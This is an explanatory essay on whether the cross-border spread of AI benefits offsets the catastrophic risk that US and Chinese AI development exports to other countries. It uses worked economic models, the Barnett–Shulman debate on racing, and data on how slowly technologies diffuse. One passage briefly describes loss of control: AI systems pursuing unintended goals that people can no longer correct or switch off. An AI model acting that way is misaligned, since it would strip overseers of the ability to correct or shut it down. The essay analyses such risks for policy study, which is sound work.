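# The spread of AI benefits across borders as an offset to exported AI risk

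## Exported AI risk and the claim that shared benefits offset it

Exported AI risk is the expected harm that AI from one country brings to people in other countries. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a small chance of an enormous disaster can count for as much as a modest harm that is certain. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable AI systems, but a disaster that began with one of those systems could kill people anywhere. Critics conclude that the two countries will run more risk than the world as a whole would choose. A common reply, called here the offset claim, is that the benefits of AI cross borders too. If cheap software, new medicines and higher productivity reach everyone, they may cancel the exported risk, and then the people who make the decisions have no special reason to be reckless.

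A *developer country* is one whose companies build frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems of the day. *Outsiders* are the people of all other countries, whether rich like Norway or poor like Malawi. At the start of 2025, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) identified the developer countries as mainly the United States and China, and noted that companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates were also trying to build frontier models.

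### A cost that lands on someone else

An externality is a harm or benefit to someone who has no part in the activity that causes it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) applies the term to AI disasters in this sense. Suppose the owner of a terraced house buys wood for a stove and enjoys the fire, while the neighbours breathe some of the smoke. The smoke is a negative externality, and because the owner isn't charged for it, the owner tends to burn more wood than the street as a whole would choose. But some of the heat also passes through the shared wall and lowers the neighbours' heating costs, which is a positive externality. Whether the owner burns too much depends on both effects.

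Very few people control how AI is developed. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, institutions in China 35, and the rest of the world 13. Private firms produced 91% of them, so company managers make many of the choices about safeguards and release. Governments could overrule those managers. Carl Shulman, who writes on AI risk, argues in a comment on the essay *What if we just didn't build AGI?* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work) that the US and Chinese governments have the power to forbid their own companies to race, if they believed the danger serious enough. Other countries have much less bargaining power, although a few control a critical part of the chip supply. The Netherlands,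 for example, is home to ASML, whose machines print the most advanced chips. The panel cites a UN trade agency's count that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance.

Catastrophic AI risk has no such boundary. "Catastrophic" here means killing at least 100 million people or being comparably bad, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) defines it. If an AI-assisted pandemic killed people at the same rate everywhere, about 96% of the deaths would occur outside the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population. The death rate might well be higher in countries that only adopt AI and have little capacity to audit it, as *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) suggests.

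Nobody can say with much authority how likely any of this is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites data from over 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38% and 51% see at least a 10% chance of disasters on the scale of a permanent loss of human control. Although these are opinions about an event with no track record, they come from people who know the technology, and a 10% chance of such a disaster is a very large expected harm to export.

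AI risk also falls on those who create it, unlike the harm in a textbook externality, which falls entirely on other people. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic model of the AI race, spreads the catastrophe symmetrically over all the players. An American government that lets a company build something lethal endangers Americans too, so it has a selfish reason to be careful, and defenders of the offset claim rely on this reason. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* goes further and models conditions under which a state would pause from self-interest alone, because the risk to itself has grown too high.

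However, self-interest gives a country little reason to reduce the risks its AI poses to people abroad. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find that an unregulated market is unlikely to mitigate AI's risks in a socially optimal way. A national regulator can correct that failure for its own citizens, but no regulator has authority over all countries. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, describes the same gap by treating safety as a public good, which one person can enjoy without leaving less for others and from which nobody can be excluded, such as a stable climate. Safety from AI disasters largely fits this definition. The firm or country that pays for it captures only part of the value, so each has a motive to wait for others to pay, and the world gets too little of it. The paper allows for an exception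 when one actor, which economists call a privileged group, has so much at stake that it provides the good for its own sake, whatever the others do. A superpower could be such an actor, but Blomquist and colleagues add that great powers acting separately may also feed the race between them.

### Three routes to catastrophe

In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, distinguishes three kinds of catastrophic risk. In *misuse*, a weak actor such as a terrorist group or a lone criminal causes chaos by using an AI system to do damage that once took the resources of a state, for example by engineering a pathogen. In *loss of control*, AI systems act on goals that their makers never intended, and people can no longer correct them or switch them off. In *concentration of power*, whoever commands the strongest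 systems, whether a company, a government or a clique inside one, uses them to escape every check on its power.

Experts disagree most sharply about loss of control. According to ASIS International's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some call it implausible and others think it likely enough to worry about.

Concentration of power affects both the harm and the benefits in the offset claim. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, lists "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits" as a single risk. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores a future in which AGI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. In such a future, outsiders suffer the harm and lose the benefits together, so nobody can estimate the two separately and subtract one from the other.

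### What can cross a border

The *benefit spillover* is what outsiders gain from a developer country's AI, minus what they pay for it and what they lose because of it. For example, a customer-service worker in Manila may get a free AI tutor and lose a job to the same technology, and both count toward the spillover.

Cheap services are the AI benefit that most visibly crosses borders. Over a billion people now use conversational AI every week, according to the UN panel. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. That programme saved people's sight because a care network already existed to treat the patients it found, and many places would lack such a network.

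Optimists see medicines and other discoveries as the larger benefit. A drug works the same way in Lagos as in Boston, but someone must first test it, make it, price it within people's reach and deliver it. So far, AI has helped mostly with the early stages of this process. The UN panel reports that automated "self-driving" laboratories have raised data throughput in materials research more than tenfold, but faster experiments are still several steps away from a medicine that patients can take.

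A third kind of benefit is productivity. Foreign firms get more done with AI tools, and buyers abroad may also gain when higher productivity in America or China makes their goods cheaper. The evidence is clearest for well-defined tasks such as writing and coding, and the panel cautions that gains on single tasks do not automatically lead to economy-wide growth.

Published knowledge spreads across borders more easily than any other benefit of AI. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. Over 3 million researchers use these predictions, and one laboratory's use of a structure doesn't limit another's.

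Most of the other benefits are not open in this way, because a company can close an account, raise a price or leave a country out of a launch, and a government can forbid exports. Blomquist and colleagues point to American restrictions on AI technology transfer in January 2025 as a step that could divide the world into haves and have-nots. Nobody can exempt a country from a pandemic, so the risk crosses borders whether or not anyone wants it to, while much of the benefit does so only if its owners find it worthwhile, as they often will. Dennis and colleagues observe that software spreads more easily than physical technology and that poorer countries are growing markets, so commerce alone might carry the benefits abroad in time. They also cite analyses in which rich countries gain sooner and by more.

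### Three meanings of "offset"

People who say that the benefits offset the risk may mean any of three things.

- **The incentive sense:** the developer country, looking after its own interests, picks the level of risk that the world as a whole would pick.
- **The welfare sense:** outsiders end up better off on balance, counting both the benefits they receive and the risk they carry.
- **The moral sense:** the benefit makes it acceptable to impose the risk on outsiders.

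An example with invented numbers shows why it is a mistake to conflate them. Suppose the only developer country bears a quarter of any expected loss and outsiders bear the rest. All amounts are in the same unit of wellbeing.

| Step in AI development | World's benefit | World's expected loss | Developer country's net | Outsiders' net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: a single step | 100 | 60 | 80 − 15 = +65 | 20 − 45 = −25 |
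| Case B: first step | 100 | 20 | 50 − 5 = +45 | 50 − 15 = +35 |
| Case B: second step | 20 | 32 | 10 − 8 = +2 | 10 − 24 = −14 |

In case A, most of the benefits stay in the developer country, which goes ahead because it gains 65. This choice is also globally efficient, because the world as a whole gains 40. The claim therefore holds in the incentive sense, even though outsiders lose 25.

In case B the two sides split the benefits evenly. The developer country takes both steps, because the second still brings it a small profit of 2. The second step costs the world as a whole 12 more than it yields, so stopping after the first would have been better, and the incentive sense fails. Outsiders gain 35 from the first step and lose 14 on the second, which leaves them 21 ahead of where they would be with no AI. The welfare sense therefore holds against that baseline, but outsiders are 14 worse off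 than if the developer country had stopped after the first step. Anyone who claims that outsiders are "better off" needs to specify the alternative, which in arguments about AI is seldom a world with no AI and more often one where the same AI arrives some years later, with more testing.

If case B offered only its first step, the developer country would choose what the world would choose, and outsiders would gain 35. Someone could still object that no one asked them, just as good odds do not excuse a surgeon who operates on a stranger without permission. The 35 is also a sum over billions of people, and it could combine large gains for some with an uncompensated chance of death for others. Benefits can also offset risk in the moral sense when outsiders as a group lose more than they gain. A person who gives extra weight to the very poor might accept such a step, provided that the gains go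 to those who have least.

### The two sides, and what would settle it

The economic writer Matthew Barnett makes the most direct case for the benefits. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett, 2026) argues that faster medical progress and greater prosperity for billions of people now alive justify speeding AI up. Barnett reasons that AI capable enough to destroy humanity would be capable enough to help it just as profoundly. Barnett would accept a year's delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but would refuse a decade's delay for a single point, because by Barnett's estimate nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved would die in the meantime. That estimate looks too high, since about 60 million people die each year of all causes, or some 600 million in a decade. In an exchange with Shulman, Barnett has also defended the offset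 in its incentive sense. The companies make a looser promise. Dennis and colleagues note that "broadly distributed benefits" is the first principle in OpenAI's charter, and that DeepMind's stated mission is for AI to benefit everyone.

On the other side, Bengio wants the world to manage advanced AI as a global public good, which implies that the builders' own incentives are not enough. The journalist Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the UN panel with him, said in the statement released with the panel's report that "the forces driving AI forward are not the forces that will deliver its benefits" (United Nations, 2026). Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, added that the benefits go to places that already have institutions, skills and data.

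Barnett adds up the gains across all of humanity, while Ressa doubts that those gains will arrive. Both can be right about much, but Barnett's total depends on the gains arriving. Most of the people who would die during a decade's delay live outside the United States and China, and their deaths can be attributed to the delay only if the new treatments would have reached them within that decade.

That is a factual question, and so is much of the rest. Testing the incentive sense requires comparing the developer country's share of the benefit from the next step in AI with its share of the expected loss added by that step. Case B shows that comparing totals can't replace this test. The welfare sense does require totals: how much benefit reaches outsiders and after how many years, how much remains once foreign companies have taken their profits and local workers have lost some of their export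 jobs, and how large the risk is to begin with. It also requires an estimate of how much a delay would improve safety. These figures are only a start for the moral sense, which also depends on whether a benefit can stand in for consent and whether outsiders had a right to share in the technology anyway.

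## When a shared benefit cancels a shared risk

A country that develops AI has no bias towards taking too much risk if its share of the world's benefit from AI equals its share of the world's expected loss. If its share of the benefit is larger, it pushes AI further than is good for the world, and if it is smaller, it stops too early. This test is stricter than the usual argument for the offset, which is that benefits and risks both spread widely.

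### The condition

Let *x* be the level of AI development, where a higher *x* means more capable systems. B(x) is the world's total benefit at that level and R(x) is its total expected loss, in the same unit. A small increase in *x* adds a marginal benefit, B′(x), and a marginal loss, R′(x). Assume that the easiest gains come first, so B′ falls as *x* rises, and that more capable systems are more dangerous, so R′ rises.

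The world as a whole does best where the next step would add exactly as much expected loss as benefit:

B′(x) = R′(x)

A developer country that looks after only its own people gets *b*B(x) and bears *r*R(x), so it stops where

*b*B′(x) = *r*R′(x)

Rearranging gives R′/B′ = *b*/*r*. If *b* is three times *r*, the developer country carries on until the last step adds three times as much expected loss as benefit to the world.

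A country can export nearly all of the risk from its AI development and still choose the level of development that is best for the world, provided its share of the benefit equals its share of the loss. Suppose it bears 1% of the loss and gets 1% of the benefit. Its net gain is then 1% of the world's net gain, so the same level of development maximises both. Similarly, someone who owns 1% of a company wants the same business decisions as someone who owns all of it, because they get 1% of both the profits and the losses.

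Suppose, using invented numbers, that B′ = 10 − x and R′ = x, and that the developer country has *b* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.1. The best level for the world is 5, where 10 − x = x. The developer country stops at 7.5, where 0.3(10 − x) = 0.1x.

| Level of development | World's benefit | World's expected loss | Developer country's net | Outsiders' net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.375 (best for outsiders) | 34.2 | 9.6 | 9.3 | 15.3 |
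| 5 (best for the world) | 37.5 | 12.5 | 10 | 15 |
| 7.5 (the developer country's choice) | 46.9 | 28.1 | 11.25 | 7.5 |

Outsiders end up with 7.5 instead of 15. They are still better off than with no AI, so someone who looked only at the totals would miss that every step of development beyond 4.375 harms them. By the end, each further unit brings them 1.75 in benefit and 6.75 in harm. The developer country gains only 1.25 by going from 5 to 7.5, so outsiders could pay it 2 to stop at 5 and both sides would be better off, if anyone could enforce the bargain.

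If the shares are reversed (*b* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.3), the developer country stops too early, at 2.5. Outsiders then get 17.5, but could have had 25 at the level that is best for the world. Countries may underfund basic research for the same reason, as they pay for it while foreigners get much of the benefit.

A bias doesn't always change the decision. In case A of the earlier example, the developer country, with *b* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.25, still chose what the world would have chosen, because the only option was a single large step. But it would also have gone ahead if that step's expected loss had been 300 instead of 60.

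### Real shares, and why the unit matters

If a catastrophe kills at the same rate everywhere and every life counts equally, *r* is a country's share of the world's population, which is about 4% for the United States. For *b* to be no larger than *r*, about 96% of the benefit of American AI must go to people outside the United States. China has roughly 17% of the world's people, so if the two governments acted as one, *r* would be about 21% and about 79% of the benefit would have to go to people in other countries.

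The United States produces roughly 26% of the world's GDP at market exchange rates. If the gains from AI follow existing output, *b* is 26%, which is 6.5 times the US share of world population. With the curves from the example above, a country with that ratio would stop at 8.7 instead of 5.

However, this comparison sets a share of dollars against a share of lives, and the condition requires both to be in the same unit. Suppose we measure both in money. American agencies value an average life at around $10 million (Jones 2025, *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*). Economists derive such figures from what people will pay to reduce their own risk of dying, and people in poor countries have much less to pay with. If the value of a life is proportional to income, the American share of the loss is also about 26%. The United States could then keep a quarter of the benefit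 without any bias.

Suppose the benefit and the loss are both measured in wellbeing, with every life counting equally, and that a 10% rise in income matters as much to a poor person as to a rich one. If AI raises all incomes by the same percentage, Americans get 4% of the benefit and bear 4% of the loss. So *b* equals *r* here too, and the ratio of 6.5 came from measuring the benefit and the loss in different units. Someone who gives extra weight to gains for the poor would put *b* even lower.

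Which unit to use is partly a moral choice. Measured in money, a death in Malawi counts for a small fraction of a death in Ohio, and many people would refuse to add up the harm from a global catastrophe that way. The choice doesn't affect what a self-interested American government does, because that government weighs American incomes against American lives either way, but it does affect the world optimum by which others judge that government.

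In both units, the equality depended on incomes rising by the same percentage everywhere. Suppose AI instead raises American incomes by 10% and foreign incomes by 5%. Measured in wellbeing, about 92% of the benefit still goes abroad, but *b* is then 7.7%, nearly twice *r*. A country with those shares would stop at 6.6 in the example. Profits that developers keep at home are one reason to expect such a gap.

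Even a country with *r* of only 4% has strong selfish reasons to be careful. Jones calculates that if a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of American GDP per head. In Jones's baseline case, the optimal spending on reducing the risk is 15.8% of GDP, even with no weight on future generations. Jones thinks we are very likely spending too little even from a selfish point of view. If so, actual governments are less careful than the self-interested country in the condition, and equal shares would not make them careful enough.

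Equal shares of AI's benefits and risks would correct how far the country pushes AI development, but safety research would still be underfunded, as with any public good. American taxpayers would pay its full cost, while about 4% of the lives it saved would be American.

### Barnett's argument from growth and extinction

In May 2025, Matthew Barnett defended the offset in its incentive sense in a comment on the essay *What if we just didn't build AGI?* The essay described AI development as a coordination problem, in which everyone might privately want caution but nobody wants to slow down first. Barnett disagreed and used a model by the Stanford economist Chad Jones to explain why.

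In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), people can leave an advanced AI running for as long as they like. Each year that it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate *g*, but there is also a probability *δ* that everyone dies. A longer run makes the survivors richer and survival less likely. Jones shows that it is best to stop when

v(c) = g/δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, as a multiple of what a person consumes in a year. For the average American it is about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and annual consumption is around $40,000. v(c) rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for another dollar.

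With growth of 10% and a risk of 1% a year, the AI should run until v(c) reaches 10. How long that takes depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing (log utility), the AI runs for 40 years, consumption rises 55-fold, and humanity accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster (a risk aversion of 2 instead of 1), the AI runs for only 4.5 years and the accepted chance of extinction is 4%. At a risk of 2% a year, nobody should switch it on in either case. Jones says the risk figures are made up, and they are meant to show how much the answer depends on them.

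The model also leaves out growth from other sources. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024), an extension of Jones's work, adds growth of 2% a year that would happen without the AI. In the case where this matters most, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. B(x) should therefore include only what AI adds to the progress people would have made anyway.

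Barnett took from Jones the idea that faster AI development would benefit the same people it might kill, including the engineers and investors behind it. Higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs would also reach far beyond the company that developed it first. Barnett concluded that "each lab's private calculus already contains a big slice of the social calculus". On this view, any apparent race between labs comes from their disagreement about how likely disaster is and how much growth is worth.

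But the benefit cancels the risk only if a country's shares of the two are equal, however large those shares are. In the worked example, the developer country had 30% of the benefit and 10% of the loss, and it went 50% further than it should have. Jones's model cannot show that the real shares are equal, because Jones assumes they are. All N people in the model get the same growth and face the same risk, so *b* = *r* for every person and every country, and N cancels out of the stopping rule. That simplification is reasonable for Jones, who asked what humanity should do, but Barnett's argument works only if it is true of the world.

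A company's share of the benefit could exceed its share of the risk by much more than a country's could. A lab with 10,000 staff employs roughly a millionth of humanity and might capture far more than a millionth of the benefit. Barnett's best answer is that more money is worth little to people who already have plenty. Jones finds that, with risk aversion at 2, even infinite consumption justifies at most a 7.1% chance of extinction, unless AI also lengthens lives. A selfish billionaire who puts the risk at 10% should therefore refuse the gamble if it offers only more money. If AI would also halve death rates, the highest acceptable risk rises to about 30%.

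The model supports the offset more strongly when it is applied to poor countries. Jones points out that people in the poorest countries would accept bigger gambles, because extra consumption is worth so much to them. With log utility, growth of 10% and a risk of 2% a year, g/δ is 5. The average American, at 6, is above that and wants the AI off. By the same formula, someone who consumes a tenth as much is at about 3.7 and wants it on until their consumption has nearly quadrupled. A rich developer country would then be too cautious for the world's poor. Bostrom (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*: other things equal, people who are poor, old or sick should want advanced AI sooner than those who are comfortable.

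That conclusion holds only if the gains reach them. The poorer person in this calculation wants the AI turned on only if their consumption would grow by at least 7.4% a year, about three quarters of the full rate. Longer lives raise the same problem. Bostrom calculates that if superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching it would lengthen the average life at any risk of extinction below 97%. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. Suppose people in the developer country got the 1,400 years and outsiders got only the 20 extra years. At any risk between 33% and 97%, launching would then lengthen the average life in the developer country and shorten it everywhere else. Bostrom mentions that the leading country's citizens might benefit more but doesn't examine the question in the paper.

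### Rivalry and relative position

Carl Shulman replied to Barnett that the people who run AI companies and governments care about who comes first, as well as about medicine and prosperity. In Shulman's account, Elon Musk helped found and fund OpenAI largely out of fear of what Google's leaders would do with AGI, and states fear how a rival would use such power against them. Commercial pressure has the same effect. A company whose models are a few months behind may lose money on every sale while its competitors earn margins of 50%, so it has to keep up to survive.

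Shulman then described how small risks accumulate. The head of a lab reasons that an AI disaster will be just as fatal if a competitor causes it, and that the competitor is probably less careful, so a little extra risk seems worth taking for a better chance of winning. The other labs reason the same way, each starting from the higher level of danger the last one created, and the least worried lab raises that level for all of them. The total risk can become very large even though no step looked reckless to the person who took it.

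Rivalry adds a term to the condition. Suppose each step also gives the developer country a prize P, an advantage over a competitor. The country now stops where *b*B′ + P = *r*R′. The prize brings no net benefit to the world, since one country gains what another loses. In the earlier example, if *b* and *r* are both 0.2, the country stops at 5 without rivalry. A prize of 1 per unit of development moves the stopping point to 7.5, the same distance that a threefold gap between *b* and *r* moved it. So even equal shares of the benefit and the risk wouldn't prevent excessive risk in a race.

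*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* has a more pessimistic result, which is that making the catastrophe worse does not slow the race when each player expects the rival to launch a dangerous system anyway. Such a player faces the catastrophe whether or not it launches first, so the loss cancels out of its decision and only the prize for winning remains. If each of two players would lose D in a catastrophe, the total loss is 2D, and each ignores the half that falls on the other.

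In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by contrast, both states pause if the catastrophe is large enough. The two papers differ mainly in what they assume about the rival. The pessimistic paper assumes a race already under way in which the rival will continue, while this one assumes both states can still choose to stop. Which assumption is more realistic depends on whether Washington and Beijing could each verify that the other had stopped.

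Both papers also suggest that shared benefits could help in a way that *b* and *r* don't capture. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the country that comes second may still enjoy spillovers from the winner's AI. The smaller the winner's advantage, the less dangerous AI has to be before a pause makes sense for both. The other paper finds that agreeing to give the loser a large enough share of the prize would remove the incentive to launch too early. Benefits that flow between the United States and China may therefore reduce risk for everyone, including countries that receive none of them. But many of the advantages states compete for are military, and a country can hardly share a military advantage without losing it.

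Barnett agreed that competition speeds up AI and that labs may take more risk because of it. But Barnett saw Musk as unusual. Sundar Pichai of Google and Satya Nadella of Microsoft seemed to be ordinary executives who want profits and market share, and Barnett thought people would pursue AI eagerly for longer lives and greater wealth even without a race. Barnett and Shulman therefore disagreed about the size of competition's effect. Barnett doubted that competitive pressures make AI progress meaningfully faster than is best for society. Shulman thought that most lab leaders who expect to build AGI would take a year or two for safety work if they had no rivals, although few would want a permanent ban.

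Barnett proposed a test for this. If the labs felt trapped, they would go as fast as they could while lobbying for rules that slowed everyone down. In May 2025, Barnett knew of no such lobbying.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Anthropic had already said, in a passage quoted by the legal publication Lawfare, that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In September, the four biggest labs endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). On 30 November, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for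 strict limits (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI leaders beg*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to have the power to block training or releases.

The labs are asking for what Barnett said trapped labs would ask for, which by his own test is evidence for Shulman. If the labs had simply become more worried as their systems improved, that would fit Barnett's view that the dispute is about facts, but greater worry alone would lead a lab to slow down by itself. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, note that the leading labs could do that at any time, and that their proposals instead depend on collaboration and some government regulation. The evidence is not conclusive, because public statements are easy to make and a company might favour rules that hurt its competitors more than itself.

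Barnett's other reply is harder to dismiss because it applies the argument about exported harm to caution. When a government slows AI with export controls, tariffs or regulation, people all over the world lose some of the benefit, while a few politicians and lobbyists get the credit. In the condition, that credit is a negative P, a private reward for stopping early. If 96% of the benefit would have gone abroad, then 96% of the loss from a needless delay falls on people who can't vote in the country that imposed it.

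The argument is sound, but it applies better to some policies than to others. Safety rules that slow development do have this drawback, but they also reduce a risk that falls mostly on outsiders. Export controls and tariffs do much less for outsiders. Governments often use them to stay ahead of a rival, and these policies keep benefits at home, which raises *b* and strengthens the incentive to go too far. A bias towards caution in one policy also doesn't reliably cancel a bias towards speed in another. A country could tax foreign chips, deny its models to poorer countries and still race its main rival to the most dangerous systems.

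Shulman does not conclude that the United States should stop on its own. In a separate comment on *What if we just didn't build AGI?*, Shulman argues that a pause by one side would narrow that side's lead and leave both countries less time for safety work when the most dangerous systems arrive. Shulman favours an agreement between governments, with each enforcing it on its own companies.

### The newest model and all the older ones

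The *b* and *r* in the condition apply to the next step, and can differ greatly from the averages over everything AI has done so far. Outsiders may gain most from older models, which are cheap and often free. A student in Nairobi who uses a two-year-old model as a tutor gets much of the benefit of AI without needing this month's release. But new catastrophic risk comes mainly from the newest systems, because they can do things no earlier system could.

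Suppose all existing models have given the world a benefit of 1,000, of which outsiders received 960. The next model would add a benefit of 20 and an expected loss of 60. The developer country would get 8 of the benefit and bear 2.4 of the loss, so it builds the model and gains 5.6. Outsiders get 12 and bear 57.6, so they lose 45.6. Across all models, including the new one, the developer country's share of the benefit is still under 5%, close to its 4% share of the loss, so someone who checked only the averages would find almost no bias.

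The next step could well be automating AI research, which the leading companies believe they may be close to doing, according to *Pacing the Frontier*. A model used for that research first benefits the company that built it, and outsiders benefit only if the models it helps develop turn out well. VandeHei and Allen report that Amodei has proposed making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Such a rule would slow the step that adds the risk without taking the tutor away from the student in Nairobi.

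Scientific discovery is the best counterargument. People can learn about existing treatments from an older model, but finding a new one may take the most capable system available, and knowledge of a cure can benefit everyone. If a medicine lowered death rates equally in every country, Americans would be about 4% of the people saved, the same as their share of the deaths in a worldwide catastrophe. So *b* could be lower for discoveries at the frontier than for everyday services, where developers charge for access. Jones finds that, with risk aversion at 2 and growth of 10%, the highest acceptable risk of extinction rises from 4.9% if AI only makes people richer to 29% if it also halves death rates. Today's frontier model will also be the cheap older model in a few years, so a halt at the frontier would eventually hurt the student in Nairobi too.

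This is a good reason to count discoveries in the marginal benefit, and for some steps they may outweigh everything else. But it doesn't make every step at the frontier worth taking. Researchers around the world use protein structures from AlphaFold, a specialised system that does one kind of task, so at least one widely shared discovery didn't need the most capable general-purpose AI. Developers can also use a new model for medicine without letting it design its successor. Anyone defending the offset has to show that the discoveries depend on the same step that adds the danger, as they might if curing ageing does require superintelligence.

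The 4% figure for medicines also assumes that patients everywhere get the treatment at the same time. If a drug reached Boston in 2030 and Lagos in 2050, *b* would be far above 4% for the first twenty years, and many people in Lagos who needed the drug would die before it arrived.

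## How long earlier technologies and medicines took to reach other countries

Over the past two centuries, countries have started using a new technology an average of about 45 years after its invention. The delay has shrunk greatly, to about six years for the internet. But poorer countries still get much less out of most technologies than rich ones, even after allowing for their lower incomes. Medicines have also reached poorer countries late or in short supply. HIV treatment took most of a decade to reach Africa in quantity, while the first Covid-19 vaccines arrived there within three months, but in very small numbers.

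### One curve, shifted sideways and down

The simplest way to track a technology is to measure the share of possible users who have adopted it. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches did this for hybrid corn in the American Midwest and found that adoption followed an S-shaped curve, starting slowly, speeding up, and slowing again as the last farmers switched. But that share ignores how much each adopter uses, so an office with one computer counts the same as an office with a computer on every desk. Economists who compare countries therefore prefer totals, such as the number of telephones or the tonnes of steel made by a given process.

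Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, built a method on the fact that these totals follow a curve of roughly the same shape in most countries. The curve lies further to the right where the technology arrived later, and lower where people use less of it. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), write it as

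y = β₁ + β₂t + β₃ ln(t − τ − D)

Here y is the logarithm of the amount of the technology in use, t is the current year and τ is the year of invention. D is the *adoption lag*, the number of years between the invention and its first use in a country. Economists usually assume that β₂ and β₃ are the same in every country, so countries differ only in D, which moves the curve sideways, and β₁, which moves it up or down.

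Often nobody recorded when the first telephone or tractor reached a country, but researchers can estimate the date from the bend in the curve. The last term makes usage grow at a rate of β₃ divided by the years since arrival. If β₃ is 1, usage grows 10% a year ten years after arrival and 2.5% a year after forty. Fast growth that is slowing sharply therefore suggests a recent arrival. The method fails when the data start long after the technology arrived, because by then the curve is almost straight.

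*Intensity of use*, which comes from β₁, measures how much a country uses a technology once it has arrived, relative to the average for rich countries and after adjusting for income. A country with a tenth of rich countries' income per head is expected to have about a tenth as many cars per head, and its intensity is below 100% only if it has fewer. Bad roads, scarce credit or a tax on imported cars could explain such a shortfall.

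The assumption that the curves have the same shape in every country holds up fairly well. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) let the curvature differ between countries and could not reject a common curvature in 94% of cases.

### Shorter delays, wider gaps in use

Comin and Hobijn's average adoption lag of 45 years covers 15 technologies in 166 countries. In an earlier draft (2008), they reported a standard deviation of 39 years, and found that differences between technologies explained 54% of the variation, while differences between countries explained only 18%. Newer technologies have spread faster, a trend that began long before computers or modern globalisation. The draft also links faster adoption to major economic successes, as lags fell sharply during Japan's rise from the late nineteenth century and during the rise of South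 Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore after 1950.

Comin and Mestieri extended earlier work to 25 technologies in 139 countries and found an average adoption lag of 42 years. They also found that poorer countries caught up in how soon they adopted a technology but fell further behind in how much they used it.

Ships and computers show both changes. According to Comin and Mestieri Ferrer (2013), an earlier version of the same paper, Indonesia's curve for steam and motor ships was 131 years behind Britain's, while Vietnam's curve for personal computers was only 11 years behind America's. But relative to the size of their economies, Britain had about two and a half times as much shipping as Indonesia, and the United States had about five times as many computers as Vietnam.

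These differences explain a large part of the income gap between countries. In 1820 average income in the West was 1.9 times that of the rest of the world, and by 2000 it was 7.2 times. When Comin and Mestieri put their estimated trends into a model of economic growth, the gap widened by a factor of 2.9, about 75% of the actual increase. Late arrival accounts for much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and less intensive use for the divergence in the twentieth. This share depends on the model, and the 2013 version put it at 80%, or 67% if demand for technology could rise faster than income. The model doesn't explain why poorer countries used the technologies less, which might be more useful to know.

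Fink and colleagues cover 31 technologies, including more recent ones such as mobile networks, solar power and electric cars. They find an average lag of 41 years and estimate that developing economies use these technologies 53% as intensively as advanced ones.

| Technology (year of invention) | Average adoption lag, years | Average intensity (advanced economies = 100%) | Countries with usable estimates |
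|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles (1779) | 117 | 86% | 25 |
| Telephone (1876) | 51 | 28% | 49 |
| Electricity (1882) | 49 | 46% | 73 |
| Cars (1885) | 39 | 24% | 60 |
| Heart surgery (1968) | 13 | 59% | 16 |
| Personal computers (1973) | 14 | 50% | 63 |
| Mobile phones (1973) | 14 | 43% | 71 |
| Internet (1983) | 6 | 44% | 43 |
| 4G mobile networks (2009) | 2 | 135% | 32 |

The 53% is probably too high because it averages all the usable estimates, and more than a quarter of those come from the advanced economies themselves, which pull the figure up. Fink and colleagues get 44% when they compare the two groups directly.

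The averages also leave out many of the places where a technology hardly arrived. Only 57% of country-technology pairs gave usable estimates. The 13-year lag for heart surgery is based on 16 countries, so it is a very poor guide to how long a patient in Chad would have waited. Africa as a region adopted most technologies between 10 and 50 years later than the world average. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) found that countries rank very similarly from one technology to another, so a country that is late with one is usually late with the next.

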